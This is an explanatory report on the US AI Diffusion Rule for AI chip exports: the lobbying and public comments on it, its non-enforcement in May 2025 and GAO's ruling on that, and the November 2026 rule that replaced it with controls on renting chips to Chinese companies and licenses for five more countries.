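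In a letter on 11 April, seven Republican senators led by Pete Ricketts of Nebraska asked Lutnick to withdraw the "rushed midnight rule" and propose an alternative before the May deadline. Deccan Herald's *US Republican senators ask Trump administration to reject Biden's AI chip rule* (2025) reports that the letter became public three days later. The Office of Senator Roger Wicker's *Wicker, Colleagues Send Letter Calling for Reform to Biden AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) lists the other signatories as Wicker, Thom Tillis, Markwayne Mullin, Ted Budd, Eric Schmitt and Tommy Tuberville. The senators objected especially to Israel's place in the middle tier. They were wrong to claim that only 18 countries would have access to American technology, since middle-tier countries could still buy it within limits that the senators themselves described.

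In a letter of 30 April, House Republicans Rich McCormick and Scott Franklin asked Lutnick either to withdraw the rule or to change its basic structure, and offered to help design a narrower one (Office of Rep. McCormick, 2025).

### Anthropic and the think tanks

Anthropic came closest to backing the rule as written. In its comment of 29 April, it asked the administration to preserve the rule and its May deadline, and to keep all of it in force while considering changes. It feared any delay would give Chinese companies time to stockpile chips. As a precedent, it cited reports that they had ordered 1.3 million of Nvidia's H20 chips, worth $16 billion, before Washington restricted that model.

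Anthropic proposed making the rule stricter in some places and more flexible in others. It wanted BIS to lower the limit on orders that didn't need a license, which was about 1,700 H100s, or roughly $40 million. It also suggested that middle-tier countries could earn more chips, or a higher tier, through strong security and agreements with Washington to prevent smuggling. Countries with a high smuggling risk would have to sign such an agreement before hosting data centers with more than 50,000 chips from American companies.

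Anthropic's evidence of smuggling varied in quality. Singaporean prosecutors had alleged a $390 million fraud involving servers, which Anthropic connected to DeepSeek. Another case involved 53,000 chips worth $12 million, or about $230 each. Anthropic estimated that an H100 cost more than $23,000, so these can't have been comparable AI chips. Nvidia publicly rebuked Anthropic, with a spokesperson saying that American firms should "focus on innovation and rise to the challenge", according to TechRepublic's *NVIDIA CEO Huang Backs AI Diffusion Rule Repeal, Calls It 'A Failure'*.

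Anthropic had its own commercial interest in the rule. It told BIS that a chip shortage was holding back American AI labs, and limits on foreign buyers would probably have left more chips for companies like Anthropic. Chhabra, who had worked in the Biden White House, had also joined the company by September 2025. His job at Anthropic invites suspicion, but it is not evidence that the company helped write the rule. Anthropic's advice did help BIS correct the 2022 chip threshold, but so did advice from OpenAI, which later criticized the diffusion rule.

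CNAS supported the rule's aims and conditionally backed its text. In *Five Objectives to Guide U.S. AI Diffusion* (2025), its experts judged that the rule could help preserve the American lead "despite its risks", and warned that even a short pause would encourage smuggling. They wanted any revision to match what BIS could enforce. They favored keeping something like the caps for countries that might overtake the United States, naming the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, while keeping small orders easy elsewhere. If the administration dropped the protections for model weights, they wanted cloud companies to check the identity of customers using enough computing power to train the most advanced models.

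The Carnegie Endowment also favored keeping some form of tiers, with better treatment for India, Israel and Poland and more effort to stop smuggling. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, supported the controls at the launch. Heim defended the rule's general approach but criticized its fixed top tier, which put him closer to CNAS than to Anthropic.

### The public comments

The rule's docket, BIS-2025-0001, contained 67 comments when the Bureau of Industry and Security closed it in mid-May. Besides the Semiconductor Industry Association, Anthropic and CNAS, the commenters included the European technology industry group DIGITALEUROPE (2025), which stressed that the United States and the EU depended on each other. A commenter from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, opposed limits on the spread of American models, arguing that worldwide use gives developers data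 they need to improve the models.

Other comments addressed issues beyond trade. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Comment on the Bureau of Industry and Security's Framework* emphasized the strategic advantage of countries that can both build advanced models and deploy them widely. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on catastrophic risks from AI, discussed how export controls might support a coordinated pause in dangerous AI development in its *Response to RFC on AI Diffusion Rule* (2025). MIRI submitted the comment on 14 May, a day after BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule.

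## Who rescinded the rule, and what replaced it

Howard Lutnick's Commerce Department undid the AI Diffusion Rule in two steps. On 13 May 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who headed BIS, announced that he had told its staff not to enforce the rule. The text stayed in the regulations for another 18 months, until a new interim final rule deleted most of it on 19 November 2026. Commerce issued that rule too, but according to its press release, the Treasury and the NSC wrote it.

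### The May 2025 announcement

Kessler acted two days before most companies would have had to comply. Commerce promised to make the repeal official in the Federal Register and to issue a replacement "in the future", according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*.

The press release exists in two versions, which the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress, compared in *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026). In the PDF, dated 12 May, Commerce is "initiating" a rescission, while on the web page of 13 May it is "announcing" one. "Initiating" was accurate, because an agency needs a new regulation to remove an old one, and Commerce had only started that process. It told GAO so in January 2026, adding that the AI Diffusion Rule would stay in the Code of Federal Regulations until the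 process was finished.

Commerce called the rule's policies "ill-conceived and counterproductive" and said dropping them would help keep the United States ahead in AI. It also objected to the burden on companies and the harm to relations with countries in the middle tier. Companies and some foreign governments had been making both complaints for months.

BIS issued three guidance documents the same day, all about China. One warned that using certain Chinese AI chips, including Huawei's Ascend models, could break US export law. BIS reasoned that Huawei had probably had the chips made with US technology but without the necessary license. A second warned companies about letting Chinese AI developers train or run models on American chips. The third told exporters how to spot buyers who might divert chips. Kessler dropped the worldwide system while threatening stricter enforcement against China.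 Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg list the penalties as fines, imprisonment and loss of export privileges.

The announcement coincided with President Trump's arrival in Saudi Arabia for a tour of the Gulf. Nvidia announced a large chip sale to the Saudi company Humain that day, and on 15 May the United States and the United Arab Emirates presented plans for a five-gigawatt data-center campus in Abu Dhabi. A campus of that size would have far exceeded the Emirates' national cap of about 50,000 H100s, though American cloud companies with universal status could have built part of it. In Riyadh, David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, criticized the rule for restricting sales to friendly countries.

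The White House therefore had a reason to want the rule gone that week, and it presumably approved a change this large. But the timing is weak evidence that the Gulf deals caused the rescission, because the 15 May deadline would have forced a decision anyway. The PDF's file name, which GAO reproduces, begins with "05.07", so Commerce may have had a draft by 7 May, before the trip. The best-documented act is Kessler's instruction to his staff.

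### What non-enforcement left in force

Kessler's order caused confusion about Chinese companies outside China. A 2023 license requirement covered companies anywhere with a parent in China or another arms-embargoed country. Holland & Knight (2026) explain that the AI Diffusion Rule had moved this requirement into the same part of the regulations as its own worldwide license requirement. When BIS stopped enforcing the worldwide requirement, companies asked whether the 2023 requirement still applied.

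BIS answered a year later, on 31 May 2026, with guidance telling exporters to "continue to seek BIS licenses" for these sales (BIS, 2026). Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D5 and Macau Headquartered* (2026) explains that the requirement was older than the AI Diffusion Rule, so BIS had suspended only the controls based on a chip's destination, and only for buyers without such a parent. Data centers could keep using and servicing the chips they already had until further notice.

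NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* reports instead that the administration had "left the door open" for a year and that nobody knew how many chips had gone through. The word "continue" in the guidance implies that these sales had been restricted all along. A BIS rule of January 2026 supports the bureau's version, since it kept a presumption of denial for exactly these buyers, according to the Federal Register (2026). The same rule allowed case-by-case approval of sales to China of chips such as Nvidia's H200. Still, BIS let the doubt last for a year. Its guidance also directed companies to the procedure for reporting their own violations, so the bureau evidently thought some had shipped chips without a license.

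According to Pillsbury, Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, challenged the legality of the announcement on 19 November 2025 by asking GAO whether the press release counted as a rule under the Congressional Review Act of 1996. The act requires an agency to send each new rule to Congress before it takes effect, and gives Congress a fast procedure for striking it down. Commerce had not sent the press release to Congress. It told GAO that the release was only the first step of a longer process and described how the department would use its discretion over enforcement.

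On 12 May 2026, GAO found that the planned rescission was not yet final, so there was no rescission for Congress to review. It found that the decision not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule was final, because Commerce had not sought comments on it or presented it as a draft, and that it applied to everyone the rule covered.

Commerce had compared its decision to the Justice Department's 2018 "zero-tolerance" policy of prosecuting everyone who crossed the border illegally, which GAO had excused from review. GAO rejected the comparison because border crossers had the same legal duties before and after that policy, while Commerce had in practice removed the duties imposed by the AI Diffusion Rule. GAO also quoted Commerce's own prediction of a "significant positive impact on the marketplace and third parties", which an internal staffing matter would be unlikely to have.

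In GAO's view, Commerce should have submitted the policy to Congress before it took effect. But GAO can't order an agency to enforce a rule, and Pillsbury concluded that companies had to make their own "risk-based decisions" about what to obey.

### The search for a replacement

The administration at first replaced the worldwide system with separate agreements, starting with the Gulf states. In July 2025 Trump also ordered Commerce to set up an American AI exports program to help companies sell complete packages of chips, models and software abroad. Neither the agreements nor the order changed the regulations.

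BIS had planned from the start to remove only part of the old rule. Under the government's spring 2025 regulatory agenda, BIS would rescind "portions" of it and issue "a more streamlined framework" for sending American AI technology abroad. This wording appears in Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Sends AI Action Plan Final Rule to OMB* (2026), a post on a blog that follows federal rulemaking.

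Work went slowly. In September 2025, The Wire China's *Walling Off China* reported that specialists were leaving Commerce, that the administration had "gutted" the NSC, and that export controls had become secondary to trade negotiations. One former official compared the situation to building "a nonproliferation regime with no physicists".

On 26 February 2026 the White House budget office received a final rule from BIS titled "AI Action Plan Implementation". In a May decision, GAO wrote that it knew of no steps toward formal repeal, but it was relying on a Commerce letter from January, before BIS submitted the rule. In March, reports about a Commerce draft prompted comparisons with the AI Diffusion Rule, and the department denied that it was going back to the old system. By August the press was reporting work on a narrower rule. It is unclear how much of the February text remained in the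 rule BIS published in November.

### The November 2026 rule

The official text of the repeal is BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which is mainly about the rental of computing power to Chinese companies. At the end of the summary, BIS says that it "formally rescinds the regulations implementing the Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule" and that the rule "has never been enforced". That is true of the rule's restrictions, but exporters could use some of its exemptions starting in January 2025.

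The repeal removed the worldwide license requirement for chips, the country tiers, the national caps, and the exceptions for buyers in allied countries and for small orders. BIS also deleted everything specific to model weights: the classification ECCN 4E091, the license requirement, the foreign direct product rule for weights and the definition of the term. Gayed (2026) lists these deletions section by section in an investment newsletter, *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*. Gayed is less clear about data centers, writing in one place that the caps on validated end users ended and in another that the whole validated end user program was removed. The program dates from October 2024, so removing it entirely would go beyond undoing the January 2025 rule.

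Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) identifies two parts of the rule that BIS kept. The first, License Exception Advanced Compute Manufacturing, lets companies move chips between countries while making them. The second is the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips. BIS needs that reach because the new controls depend on its ability to regulate chips bound for a data center in almost any country.

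#### Renting chips to Chinese companies

Chinese companies could rent chips abroad until November 2026 because BIS had decided in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that providing computing capacity over a network was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

Under the new rule, a supplier needs a license to ship advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows they will go into a data center providing more than 12 million TPP to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or an arms-embargoed country such as China. An H100 is rated at about 15,800 TPP, so the limit is about 760 H100s, less than half of what one middle-tier buyer could have bought each year under the old small-order exception.

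The limit is also low for training. At 16-bit precision, 12 million TPP equals 7.5 × 10<sup>17</sup> operations per second. Even at the chips' theoretical peak speed, a company renting that much would need more than four years to perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the point at which the AI Diffusion Rule would have begun to control a model's weights. So BIS left room for ordinary computing and small models, but set the limit well below the scale of the largest training runs.

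BIS tried to close several loopholes in the limit. Data centers that share work over a network count as one, so an operator can't split a Chinese customer's order between connected sites. The control also applies if a data center takes on Chinese customers after the chips have arrived, and it covers chips built into foreign-made servers. Suppliers and operators have to investigate who owns their customers. BIS exempted the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies, which it did not consider the same security threat.

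Data centers that already provided this much computing to such companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a license or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster also calls the rule's claims about the legality of earlier arrangements "contestable". Operators who relied on the old position about cloud access may dispute those claims.

#### Five more countries

The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that Lutnick found a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion in these countries. The commerce secretary can add other countries after consulting the secretary of state or the national security adviser. BIS published no scores or test for choosing the five, which was also a complaint about the old tiers.

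Companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States don't need the license in these five countries, but their suppliers have to file reports. According to Gayed, the reports are monthly and the first cycle began on 1 December 2026. BIS also restored the earlier license requirements for other groups of countries it considers risky, including the Gulf states.

Under a separate rule, BIS presumes that an advanced chip is a restricted AI chip if BIS has not approved the chip's designer, and the factory must show otherwise before shipping the chip freely. The November 2026 rule also gives factories fewer ways to rebut this presumption if the designer is in a country to which exporting such chips requires a license.

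#### Reach compared with the old rule

The following table compares the treatment of some typical cases.

| Case | AI Diffusion Rule | November 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Polish company buying chips for its own use | Small orders exempt; larger ones under a national cap | No license |
| Malaysian company buying chips for its own use | Small orders exempt; larger ones under a national cap | License |
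| American cloud company in Malaysia | Universal status, with at most 7 percent of its computing power there | No license, but reports |
| Company in the United Arab Emirates | Small orders exempt; larger ones under a national cap | License |
| Data center abroad renting more than 760 H100s to a Chinese company | Limits mainly on training very large models | License for the chips |
| Weights of the most advanced closed models | License, with exceptions | No specific control |

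The new rule covers far fewer countries and sets no national quotas, but it is stricter for some buyers. A Malaysian company that wanted 1,000 H100s could have used the small-order exception under the old rule, but now it needs a license. A Japanese cloud company building in Malaysia also needs one, while an American competitor building there doesn't. The change clearly benefits Oracle, which had risked exceeding the old 7 percent limit in Malaysia.

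BIS also kept some of the AI Diffusion Rule's diplomatic pressure, though it moved from offering countries more chips in return for cooperation to mostly threatening them with fewer. It warned that countries tolerating evasion could face import restrictions, new license requirements or a lower status in the export control system.

BIS again issued an interim final rule without seeking public comment first. The new rule took effect on the day of publication, whereas Biden's January 2025 rule gave most companies 120 days to comply. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027, two months after the new rule took effect.

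### The Treasury, the NSC and the timing

In its press release for the November 2026 rule, BIS (2026) describes the text as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the NSC. Under Biden, the NSC had also set the aims of major chip controls, but BIS wrote the regulations.

The statement is good evidence that the direction came from outside Commerce, since agencies seldom credit others for their own rules. It is weaker evidence about who drafted the rule, which runs to 132 pages, amends ten parts of the export regulations, and would have been hard to write without BIS's specialists. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* cites two people familiar with the process who described Commerce as finishing the work. Both accounts can be true if the Treasury and the NSC supplied the policy and much of the text, and BIS turned it into a regulation.

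The release does not explain the wording or name any drafter. Commerce may have wanted to distance itself from a rule that would annoy chip companies, or the White House may have wanted the credit. The staff losses The Wire China reported in 2025 would help explain why Commerce needed outside help, but they make the NSC's part more surprising, because it had lost experts too. The release also does not mention Kessler, so it does not show what part he played or whether he still headed BIS.

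The Treasury's involvement may have had to do with trade. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had led talks with China in 2025, and the new rule came shortly before a meeting between Trump and Xi Jinping (Wang 2026, *U.S. to Clamp Down On AI Chip Loophole*). A department negotiating with Beijing would want a say in a rule aimed at Chinese companies. The rule's text gives the Treasury no continuing role, and the commerce secretary decides which countries to add.

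Press reports also connected the rule to a scandal at Nvidia. Tang (2026), in *AI chip export restrictions target China's access to U.S. technology*, reports that Jensen Huang had resigned as the company's chief executive the week before, after scrutiny of his ties to a Chinese executive who used to lead Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls the rule the first policy response to the scandal. The scandal may have hurried the rule's release and could explain some provisions that Morrison Foerster says few people had expected. But officials were already drafting the rule in August, so the scandal can't explain the rule as a whole.
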